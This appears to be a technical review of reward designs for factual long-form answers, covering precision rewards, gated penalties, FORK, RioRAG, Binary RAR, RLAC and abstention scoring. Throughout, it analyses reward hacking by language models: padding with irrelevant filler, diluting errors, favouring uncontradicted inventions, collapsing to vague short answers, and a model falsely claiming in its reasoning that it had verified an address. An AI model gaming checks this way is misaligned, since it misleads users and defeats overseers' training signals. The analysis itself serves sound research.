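Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding only precision leads to much shorter answers, but the ablation shows no such effect. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 with precision alone. The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason, and filler probably explains some of the rest, given the 43.5% win rate.

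An example about Bellevue Hospital in New York shows both the improvement and its limits. The base model's answer includes a deadly riot in the psychiatric ward in 1839 and the claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model's answer has far fewer specific details. But it gives the hospital's address twice and adds remarks, for example that the emergency department's workload shows its importance in urgent care. In its chain of thought, the model writes that the address should be correct, "as I've verified it before", though it had no way to look anything up.

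### How common filler is

Amatya and colleagues trained a model with the same reward, using about a tenth of the original number of steps, and looked for filler in its answers. They used a language model to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant. An early version of their run left out the judge's preference, and its biographies show how far an answer can drift from the question:

| Requested biography | What the answer describes instead | First term of the reward |
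|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | Garden designers in general | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origin of the name | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen, artist | Japanese art of the same period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

A score of 0.93 requires at least 13 supported claims. The answer about Suarez included a disclaimer that the model might know nothing about him, then reached that score with claims such as garden designers considering the climate and the soil. Adding the judge's preference would hardly have changed the ranking of such answers, since it can contribute at most 0.1.

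Amatya and colleagues found at least one filler claim in about two fifths of long answers across all the methods they tested, except one that gave one-word answers. For the model trained with the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, which confirms that the formula gives credit for filler. This doesn't show that training with the reward made filler more common, because 36% of that model's biographies contained filler, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers.

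Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on AlpacaFact's more varied questions. The model trained with this reward lost the least on biographies (34.2% to 30.1%) and the most on AlpacaFact (62.4% to 47.1%). The untrained base model also lost 7 points on biographies and 13 on AlpacaFact, so much of the filler was there before any factuality training. These drops are upper limits on the effect of filler because the human audit showed that the filter also removes many relevant claims, which would make the filter risky to use in a reward.

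Some of the padding is on topic. VERISCORE extracted two almost identical claims that the activist Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader from one biography of her, and counted both as supported. It also extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and labeled them supported.

### Penalizing errors only in good answers

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 235-billion-parameter medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. The model's main reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular question. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, which is negative if the criterion describes something the answer should avoid. A judge model decides which criteria apply to the answer, and a formula turns the result into a task reward between 0 and 1.

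This reward encouraged the model to add rare clinical details, which increased hallucination. Dou and colleagues identify two ways a model can exploit the obvious correction, a penalty proportional to the share of unsupported claims. The model can dilute its errors with correct but unimportant statements, or become so cautious that its answers are no longer useful.

To limit dilution, they group claims with similar meanings, using numerical representations of the text, and keep one claim from each group. Ten paraphrases of the same fact then count once. Each remaining claim *k* gets a weight w<sub>k</sub>, its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. If b<sub>k</sub> is 1 for a claim that the checker labels refuted or uncertain and 0 for a supported one, the factual penalty is

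$$R_{\text{fact}}=-\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Dou and colleagues intend the weights to make errors in the main diagnosis count more than errors in marginal remarks. The formula supports this only indirectly, because it compares each claim with the answer's own sentences, not with the question. An irrelevant fact in its own sentence would get a high weight. So although grouping stops repetition, a model could still dilute its errors with varied true statements.

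To prevent excessive caution, they apply the penalty fully only to answers that already do well on the task:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+\sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}}-0.85}{0.20}\right)R_{\text{fact}}$$

The logistic function σ scales the penalty for false claims according to the task reward. It is below 0.01 when the task reward is 0.75, exactly 0.5 at 0.85, and above 0.99 at 0.95. A model that is still learning to give useful medical answers therefore receives almost no penalty for false claims, and the penalty grows as its answers improve.

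The gate has an odd consequence, which the following totals illustrate.

| Task reward | Total if 4% of weighted claims fail | Total if 25% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.80 | 0.797 | 0.781 |
| 0.90 | 0.863 | 0.669 |
| 1.00 | 0.960 | 0.750 |

When a quarter of the claims fail, an answer with a task reward of 0.80 earns more than one with a perfect task reward, so the model would earn more by staying just below the point where the penalty starts. The slope of the gate implies that this can happen whenever more than 8% of the weighted claims fail. In later tests, about 8.3% of the model's claims were refuted or uncertain when it was trained without the factual penalty, compared with 4.5% when it was trained with the penalty. The average answer is therefore mostly outside the range where this can happen, but answers to hard questions may not be.

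Dou and colleagues compared three rewards, starting each training run from the same intermediate version of the model. The task reward alone brought the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, to about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 0.08. Adding a constant penalty reduced hallucination but sharply lowered medical performance. The grouped and gated penalty reduced the hallucination rate to about 0.035 and kept the score near 0.665. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the gate from that of the grouping and weights.

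The final model shows the same pattern. Compared with a version trained without the factual penalty, it had a lower HealthBench score (65.1 vs. 66.2) but also lower rates of refuted claims (2.45% vs. 4.68%) and uncertain claims (2.07% vs. 3.64%). These rates come from the same kind of checker that produced the reward, but with a stronger claim extractor and live searches.

The training checker's extractor found 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same text, so more than a quarter of those claims could go unpenalized. To save searches, the system also reused verdicts for claims with similar meanings, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it could treat statements with slightly different drug doses as equivalent. They rely on the grouping and weights to correct such errors. But grouping also works by similarity, so it too could merge a correct dose with a wrong one.

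Dou and colleagues also tested whether the model's false claims agreed with its own stored beliefs. The share that agreed rose to 44.9% after training with the penalty. They conclude that the training mainly stopped the model from contradicting what it knew and did not add new knowledge. Errors that the model believes are the hardest to remove with a reward.

Models can learn to exploit a rubric that never changes. Dou and colleagues saw long-winded answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details, so they added new criteria during training. A model looks for flaws in high-scoring answers and drafts criteria that penalize them, and medical experts approve or reject the drafts. A new criterion takes effect only if answers often violate it, and it lapses once they stop violating it.

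### Making unnecessary sentences costly

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, argue that rubrics cause trouble because most criteria require something to be present. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, which is a form of recall. A model can keep adding sentences in the hope of meeting one more criterion, with no penalty if most of them are useless or false.

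Their remedy, FORK, adds a measure of precision. A language model divides the answer into units of roughly one sentence each, and a grader decides which units help to meet each criterion. Every criterion that the answer meets has one point of credit to share equally among its units. A unit is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the grader sets for each answer. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct, and the reward combines it with recall:

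$$R=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec}+\text{Rec}}$$

If β is 1, this is the ordinary harmonic mean. A higher β gives recall more weight.

Suppose a rubric has three equally important criteria and an answer has five sentences, all true. The first two sentences together meet one criterion and receive half a point each. The second sentence also meets another criterion on its own, for a total of 1.5 points. The third criterion is unmet, and the other three sentences contribute nothing. If sentences need at least 0.5 points to count as necessary, two of the five qualify, so precision is 0.40, recall is 0.67 and the reward is 0.50. Deleting the three unnecessary sentences raises precision to 1 and the reward to 0.80, whereas it would not change the ordinary coverage reward.

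Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with several rewards. In the table, GPT-5.4 judged the results, and length is probably in characters.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate against base model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, plus criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
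| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The coverage reward produced answers almost four times as long as the base model's, and GPT-5.4 preferred them in only 3.1% of cases. One answer, to a question about coughs caused by allergies, met more criteria by answering the same question several times. After signing off with "Stay well!" and the model's name, it added a note, a longer explanation and a list of drugs, much of it repeated.

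Adding brevity and accuracy to the rubric barely helped, probably because they were only two criteria in a long list. OnlineRubrics, which adds new criteria throughout training by comparing answers with the base model's, did only slightly better. The paper's headline improvement, from 10.6% to 68.0%, is relative to OnlineRubrics, not the plain coverage reward.

How the two measures are combined also matters. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead of the harmonic mean, precision rose slightly, from 53.2% to 55.3%, but recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. In a simple average, a point of precision makes up for a lost point of recall, however low recall already is. With β set to 1.25, recall was 35.8%, as high as with the coverage reward, and precision was 49.0%, almost twice what it was with that reward.

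FORK mostly restored the factual accuracy lost in coverage training, without raising it above the base model's. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5.4 rated the base model's answers 4.90 for correctness, the coverage-trained model's 3.77 and FORK's 4.81. The grader that supplied the reward had no documents to check claims against. In a test on 40 answers, its correctness labels had a correlation of 0.70 with the majority label from three stronger models, and its direct judgements of necessity had a correlation of only 0.53. Sharing out credit seems to avoid some of the error in judging necessity directly. When Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences that this method had marked as unnecessary, recall hardly fell until they had removed 40% of all sentences.

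### Rewarding coverage of retrieved facts

Many factual questions have no written rubric. In *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) build rubrics automatically from web pages. Their method, RioRAG, is for models that read retrieved pages before answering, so it can reward facts the model has never stored.

For each of 10,000 questions from an online forum, the system retrieves web pages, and a model extracts short facts from each page. It then merges duplicates into one checklist. The reward *s* is the share of the checklist that the answer covers. If the answer's length *l* exceeds a limit l<sub>0</sub>, the reward shrinks:

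$$r=s\cdot\exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{l-l_0}{\tau}\right)^{m}\right]$$

The constants k, τ and m set how fast the reward shrinks with length. With invented values of k = 1, m = 2, and 500 words for both l<sub>0</sub> and τ, an answer of 1,000 words keeps 37% of its reward. Even if it covered the whole checklist, it would earn less than a 500-word answer that covered half. The length limit applies only to the final answer, so the model can reason for as long as it needs.

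On LongFact, the trained model covered 72.8% of the expected facts, compared with 49.6% when a model just read the pages and answered, and 62.8% after DPO. Coverage fell to 56.2% without the length limit, and to 37.0% when the system built the checklist from whole pages without first extracting facts. The drop without the length limit is surprising, since longer answers have more room for facts. Wang and colleagues report that, without the limit, answers kept growing while the reward stayed almost the same, so the extra text evidently covered little more of the checklist.

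RioRAG's reward has no direct penalty for false claims, but the hallucination rate on another benchmark, RAGChecker, fell from 37.0% to 20.9%. A likely reason is that every false or unsupported sentence takes up space that could hold a fact from the checklist. This works only while answers are close to the length limit, since a short answer could include several false claims without lowering its reward.

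### The same padding under four rewards

To compare these designs, consider the earlier answer with six supported claims out of ten. Suppose each claim has its own sentence and equal weight, all six supported claims are relevant, and the answer covers 60% of the rubric or checklist. The table shows how each reward changes when the model adds ten true statements that don't help answer the question.

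| Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First term of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 0.545 | 0.762 |
| Baichuan-M3's factual penalty, ten different statements | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Baichuan-M3's factual penalty, ten paraphrases of one statement | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| RioRAG | 0.60 | 0.60, or less if the answer is too long |

Only FORK directly penalizes the padding. It uses a rubric that lists what the answer should contain, so the penalty is only as accurate as the rubric. If a rubric for a biography of Yo-Yo Ma covers his birthplace and instrument but not his teachers, a correct sentence about his teachers lowers the reward as much as a sentence about cellos in general.

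## All-or-nothing rewards for the whole answer

A graded reward gives partial credit, so a model can raise its score by adding safe statements without fixing its errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues remove partial credit with their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). The reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one wrong date scores the same as an answer with ten.

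The verifier's instructions list what counts as an error, such as a wrong date, name, place or cause. They exclude omissions, reasonable inferences, and information that the passages neither support nor contradict.

If the passages contradict all four errors in the earlier ten-claim answer, adding ten true but irrelevant claims no longer raises the reward. Correcting two of the errors doesn't raise it either, because the reward changes only when all four are gone.

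### Why every uncertain claim costs reward

Suppose claim *i* passes with probability p<sub>i</sub>, independently of the others. The expected reward for an answer with *n* claims is then

$$p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n$$

Adding a claim multiplies the expected reward by that claim's chance of passing, so an uncertain claim always lowers it. Under the graded reward, a claim with an 80% chance of passing was worth adding to a weak answer. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it lowers the expected reward by a fifth, however good the rest of the answer is. Deleting a claim with a 50% chance of passing doubles the expected reward, while deleting one with a 95% chance raises it by only about 5%, so the incentive to delete is strongest for the most doubtful claims.

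| Chance that each claim passes | Answer with 5 claims earns 1 | Answer with 20 claims earns 1 | Eight answers with 20 claims all earn 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 91% |

An answer with no claims always passes, so the reward gives the model no incentive to include detail. Only the KL penalty in the training objective discourages the model from dropping detail.

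### What the KL penalty preserves

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this combination aims at. Without the penalty, every model that produces only passing answers is equally good, including one that repeats a single safe sentence. With the penalty, there is one best distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

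The exponential is the same for every passing answer, so passing answers keep their probabilities relative to each other, and failing answers become less likely relative to them. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the reference model with its failing answers removed. Chen, Asai and colleagues similarly argue on theoretical grounds, in the 2026 conference version of their paper, that their method preserves the distribution of error-free answers.

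Even this ideal result has shorter answers on average than the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answers with 5 claims half the time and 20 claims the other half, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing. If we remove every answer with a failed claim, 68% of the remaining answers are short, and the average falls from 12.5 claims to about 9.8.

Real models may do worse, because a neural network usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly and can much more easily learn a few answers that always pass. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that generates sequences of three symbols, which pass if the first and last symbols match. Each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the model can't learn the rule. Nine sequences pass, but at a β of 0.2 the model puts 97% of its probability on three of them, and at 0.1 it puts 97% on one. The tiny model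 is very different from a language model, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction.

By Dymetman's formula, a β of about 0.23 would raise the share of passing answers from 10% to 90%. Chen, Asai and colleagues used much weaker penalties, with β set to 0.001 and 0.003. In theory, both values would eventually remove almost every failing answer, so the length of training probably matters as much as the exact penalty. The researchers also stopped a run if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their general-ability benchmarks.

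### When a whole group scores zero

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that with a pass-or-fail reward, this happens whenever all the answers pass or all fail. When all fail, training treats an answer with one error the same as one with fifteen fabricated claims, whereas a graded reward would rank the first higher.

The last column of the table shows that, with 20 claims per answer, groups where every answer scores zero are rare if each claim has a 95% chance of passing, but make up 91% of groups if the chance is 80%. When only one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with −0.38 for each of the others. On a hard prompt, that answer is likely to be short or vague, so some of the strongest updates train the model to say less.

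A common remedy is to keep sampling. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, generates extra answers and discards prompts whose answers all pass or all fail. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the cost of a related approach, which samples answers to one prompt until there is at least one pass and one failure. If a share *p* of answers pass, the expected number is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

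If an answer with 20 claims earns a reward only when every claim is correct, and the claims are independent, a model must generate on average about 3 answers to earn one reward when each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, and about 87 when each has an 80% chance.

Counting only contradictions lets more answers pass than requiring support for every claim, which makes the problem less severe but does not remove it. Chen, Asai and colleagues did not try the binary reward with DPO because identical scores on many prompts would have made collecting pairs inefficient.

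### Fewer errors at the same quality

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that had already been fully post-trained. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of claims that a checker based on GPT-4.1 models did not find supported by retrieved passages. This is a stricter test than the reward, which is based only on contradictions. WildHallucinations has questions about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers to general instructions and adjusts the scores for length.

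| | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the most factual answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, overall quality rating | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, graded VERISCORE reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
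| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The graded reward achieved most of Binary RAR's reduction in hallucination and matched it on WildHallucinations. The two differed more in answer quality, as the graded reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points and Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. On the 4-billion-parameter model, Binary RAR did better on both measures, with a hallucination rate of 37.7% against 46.9% for the graded reward and an AlpacaEval score of 43.0 against 38.4.

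Rewarding overall quality alone made hallucination worse. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's quality rating by only 0.1 on a 0–10 scale.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the graded reward, which Chen, Asai and colleagues describe as VERISCORE alone, without the judge's preference that improved answer quality for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The stopping rule also helps explain why Binary RAR kept its general abilities, since the rule relied on the same benchmarks that appear in the results. However, the researchers stopped the graded run after 1,000 steps, about half the usual number, and it still lost far more on AlpacaEval than Binary RAR did.

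The biographies show how Binary RAR lowered the rate. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely moved, from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about 4 correct ones would have remained. It evidently had a usable signal of which claims were doubtful. (These counts imply somewhat lower hallucination rates than the table does, possibly because one calculation averages over answers and the other pools all claims.)

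On AlpacaEval, answers also became shorter, but the win rate without length adjustment barely changed, at 59.3% compared with 59.4%. In one answer about US states named after royalty, the trained model left out the base model's errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island and added relevant examples.

### Does a binary reward resist hacking?

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward inherently resists reward hacking because it gives no partial credit for changes of style. In their ablations, however, this resistance depended on the penalty coefficient β. With β at 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which lowered both its hallucination rate and its AlpacaEval score. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. They used the lower value for their main 8-billion-parameter model, so the ablation may concern the smaller model, and a penalty that is safe for one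 model may be too weak for another.

They also tried three other rewards, each of which lowered the quality of the answers:

- **VERISCORE with a threshold.** The reward was 1 if VERISCORE gave at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It remained sensitive to the style of the answer.
- **The share of claims without a contradiction.** As mentioned earlier, the model moved towards correct but less relevant statements.
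- **A rating from 0 to 10.** The same verifier rated how confident it was that the answer had no errors. The model exploited its preference for certain styles.

The threshold result shows that a binary score alone does not prevent padding. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 10 fails, but adding three true filler claims brings it to 7 out of 13, and it passes with all six errors intact. Binary RAR protects against padding by requiring that the answer contain no contradicted claims. This requirement also encourages short answers, so Binary RAR replaces one form of hacking with another, which the KL penalty and early stopping have to control. These controls may need tuning for each model, and a rerun in *Only Say What You Know* changed the average F1 of Qwen3-8B by only about 0.1 points.

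### Inventions that no document contradicts

The larger weakness is that the reward counts only contradictions, so a false claim passes if the documents contain nothing about it, as in the earlier example of invented Yo-Yo Ma albums.

An all-or-nothing reward can make an invention safer than an honest attempt at a fact. Suppose a model gives a person's birth year correctly 90% of the time, and the documents contain the right year. Stating a year carries a 10% risk of losing the whole reward. An invented childhood anecdote might carry only a 2% risk, because hardly any page would contradict it. A model that responded only to the reward would drop the birth year before the anecdote.

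Training can also leave such inventions uncorrected. If every answer about an obscure painter contains a different made-up exhibition and no document mentions any of them, all eight answers score 1, which gives GRPO as little training signal as eight zeros would. The most obscure subjects may not appear in training, because the researchers dropped prompts with too little evidence.

The test results suggest that the model did not exploit this weakness much. The final checker counted unsupported claims as hallucinations, and the hallucination rate for biographies still fell by 30 points. The caution the model learned on claims that documents can contradict probably carried over to other claims. But an average of five claims per biography still lacked support, and the counts do not separate claims the documents contradicted from claims they did not address.

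### Requiring support for every claim

The obvious fix is to demand evidence for each claim. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* does this in a reward with three parts:

$$R=f_{\text{claim}}-0.2\,p_{\text{format}}-0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

The first part is 1 only if the reference material supports every claim. The format penalty applies to garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some additional information, and 1 for one that only just answers the question. A correct but bare answer therefore scores 0.8, and a rich answer with one unsupported claim scores 0.

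The density penalty is too small to offset the incentive to be brief unless the model is very reliable. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, a rich answer with 20 claims has an expected reward of 0.36, while a bare one with 5 claims has 0.57. The rich answer has the higher expected reward only when each claim's chance of being correct is above about 98%.

Requiring support also makes the reward much more sensitive to missed evidence. The earlier calculation from the VERISCORE audit estimated that the checker accepts a true claim 81% of the time. If rejections were independent, an answer with 20 true claims would pass such a checker only 1.5% of the time, and an answer with 5 would pass 35% of the time. The December 2025 study used a different checker and chose questions with suitable reference documents, so its checker may have rejected true claims less often.

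For some training questions, the model could read the reference text, and the checker tested whether the answer stayed faithful to it. For others, only the checker had the documents. The researchers built this second set from trivia questions that one of their models had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, which makes groups with mixed scores more likely. They removed the KL penalty and, as in DAPO, discarded groups with identical scores.

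The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Of the three tests, only FACTS Grounding supplies the text. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| | Answers with no incorrect claim | Correct claims, share | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| FACTSCORE biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
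| LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Training helped most with biographies, where the base model was usually wrong. On the other two tests, most of the claims that training removed were correct. On LongFact, the model lost six correct claims per answer and about two incorrect ones. A second model, MiMo-7B, lost correct claims on all three tests.

The figures for whole answers also make the method look better than it is, because an answer with no claims counts as correct. The trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography prompts, so refusals may account for much of the rise from 5.0% to 44.2%.

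To restore detail, the researchers tried adding a reward for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this did not make answers much longer. They suspect that the judge disliked the original model's answers because those contained so many hallucinations. They also tried rewarding the number of claims relative to the original, which did lengthen the answers, but these were less accurate than answers from the other methods.

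The study also compared its all-or-nothing score with a graded one, the share of supported claims. The graded score did marginally better on the accuracy of individual claims, and the difference for whole answers was small. This weakens the case that a binary score is better in itself, but the comparison did not cover the overall quality of answers, where Binary RAR had its clearest advantage.

### Checking only the likeliest error

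Under an all-or-nothing rule, a checker can stop as soon as it finds one error. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, build a training method on this fact. Let R(c) be 1 if claim *c* is correct and 0 if not. An answer is fully correct exactly when its worst claim is correct:

$$\prod_c R(c)=\min_c R(c)$$

RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic) trains a second model, the critic, to find the claim in a biography that is most likely to be wrong. The critic outputs the claim and the sentence it is supposed to come from. A separate program, the validator, confirms that the claim appears in that sentence, so that the critic can't make one up, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia with FACTSCORE's verifier. The biography passes if the claim is correct; otherwise, it fails and the critic succeeds.

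For each person, the generator writes ten biographies, and DPO trains it to prefer those that pass. DPO also trains the critic to prefer disputing claims that turn out to be false. In one biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic wrongly disputed the claim that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic correctly disputed the claim that she led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, since the prayer took place in a church hall.

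The critic determines how strict the reward is. If it picked one claim at random from a biography, the biography would pass with a probability equal to its factual precision, so the reward would be graded on average. If it always found an error when one existed, the reward would be all-or-nothing. Training the critic therefore makes the reward stricter as the generator improves, which may help avoid the long run of zeros that a perfect checker would produce at the start.

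Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, which they told to write exactly eight sentences. FactTune checks every claim, while the reward model scores the text without checking any claims.

| | Correct / incorrect claims | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.5 / 12.0 | 65.3% | |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 / 8.9 | 72.3% | |
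| FactTune | 25.1 / 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 / 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune. For four-sentence answers, it needed 4.4 times fewer, because the number of checks grows with the number of claims in FactTune but not in RLAC. These figures count calls to the validator and exclude the compute used to run and train the critic.

The gain in precision is less certain. RLAC led by 2.2 points here and by 1.0 point with four-sentence answers. Over three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, RLAC averaged 83.1% and FactTune 79.3%, each with a standard deviation of under two points. On medical questions, RLAC scored 95.5% with 6.8 times fewer checks than FactTune, which scored 94.5%. FACTSCORE supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so any errors it makes affect both.

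The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it, the 4-billion-parameter model reached slightly higher precision than with a trained critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but it produced fewer correct claims per biography (17.8, against 21.6 with a trained critic and 19.6 for the base model). The generator had learned to avoid the kinds of claim that the frozen critic usually questioned, and the share of the critic's objections that were unfounded rose to about 81%. Reliable labels also matter. When the validator's verdicts were random, precision fell slightly below the base model's.

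The experiments fixed the number of sentences, so the model could not stop early, which is the easiest way to earn the reward. They therefore do not show how RLAC would behave if the model could choose its own length. The critic also starts as a copy of the generator and uses its own knowledge to select claims for checking. If both models have learned the false claim that Lang Lang is a violinist, the critic is unlikely to flag it, and the validator won't check it unless the critic does.

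## Hedging, abstention and stated confidence

The rewards described so far mostly teach a model to leave out doubtful claims. A model can also keep a claim and mark the doubt, as in "she may have been born in Lyon". Whether training encourages this depends on how the checker treats such a sentence. The checker can drop it because it asserts nothing definite, check it as if it read "she was born in Lyon", or count it as true because it is too weak to contradict.

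Suppose a biography makes eight claims besides the birthplace, and six of them are supported. The table shows the expected factual precision for different ways of handling the birthplace, depending on how likely Lyon is to be right.

| | 40% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves the birthplace out | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The model states it plainly | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| The model hedges, and the checker drops the hedge | 0.75 | 0.75 |
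| The model hedges, and the checker reads a plain claim | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| The model hedges, and the checker counts it as true | 0.78 | 0.78 |

If the checker ignores hedged claims, hedging a claim scores the same as leaving it out, so the model can hedge most of an answer and be scored only on the few claims that remain. If the checker treats hedged claims as plain ones, the word "may" doesn't affect the score, so a precision reward gives the model no reason to use it. If the checker counts hedged claims as true, hedging scores higher than a plain statement even when the model is 90% sure, and an invented claim such as "she may have trained as a dentist" also raises the score.

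None of these rules tests whether the doubt was justified. Papers also differ in how they score complete refusals. Amatya and colleagues compared five methods, and among the methods' original metrics, one gives credit for refusals and another excludes them. In their own long-form tests, Amatya and colleagues give an answer without claims a precision of zero.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

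For questions with one right answer, OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a scoring rule that makes the value of doubt explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

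This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. For 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.

Plain accuracy is the case where *t* is zero. Wrong answers then lose no points, so a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Guessing a stranger's birthday, for example, gives it a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point that it would not get by answering "I don't know".

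OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column shows the score per 100 questions, with 1 point subtracted for each wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy but far worse with the penalty. A model that declined every question would score 0 with the penalty, higher than either model.

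Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. OpenAI wants established benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. If the threshold is stated, a model does best at every setting by answering whenever its confidence exceeds the threshold. If it is hidden, a model that abstains often may score higher under some penalties, and one that abstains rarely may score higher under others.

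Models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions a model does not answer correctly and measures the share it answers wrongly. The SimpleQA results above give a rate of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. SimpleQA also uses short answers, and a model that declines a short question may still include a doubtful date in a long biography.

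### Learning to decline

Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, also taught models to decline to answer short questions. It gives 1 for a right answer or a statement of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore never scores lower than answering, so a model trained on this reward alone could learn to decline every question.

The KL penalty prevents this. In the ideal case from the previous section, training removes only the wrong answers, so right answers and refusals stay in their original proportion to each other. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and declines 2% of the time. The trained model would then answer it 97% of the time. For a question that the base model answers correctly 1% of the time and declines 8% of the time, the trained model would answer 11% of the time. The same reward produces answers to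 familiar questions and refusals on unfamiliar ones, as long as the base model sometimes declines.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on PopQA, which has short questions about people, places and works, and GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The model was prompted to say "I don't know" when unsure. Some of the shares were calculated from the published rates.

| | PopQA, before → after | GPQA, before → after |
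|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% → 18.0% | 48.8% → 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
| Declined | 8.4% → 55.2% | 1.2% → 27.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% → 40.2% | 49.4% → 60.9% |

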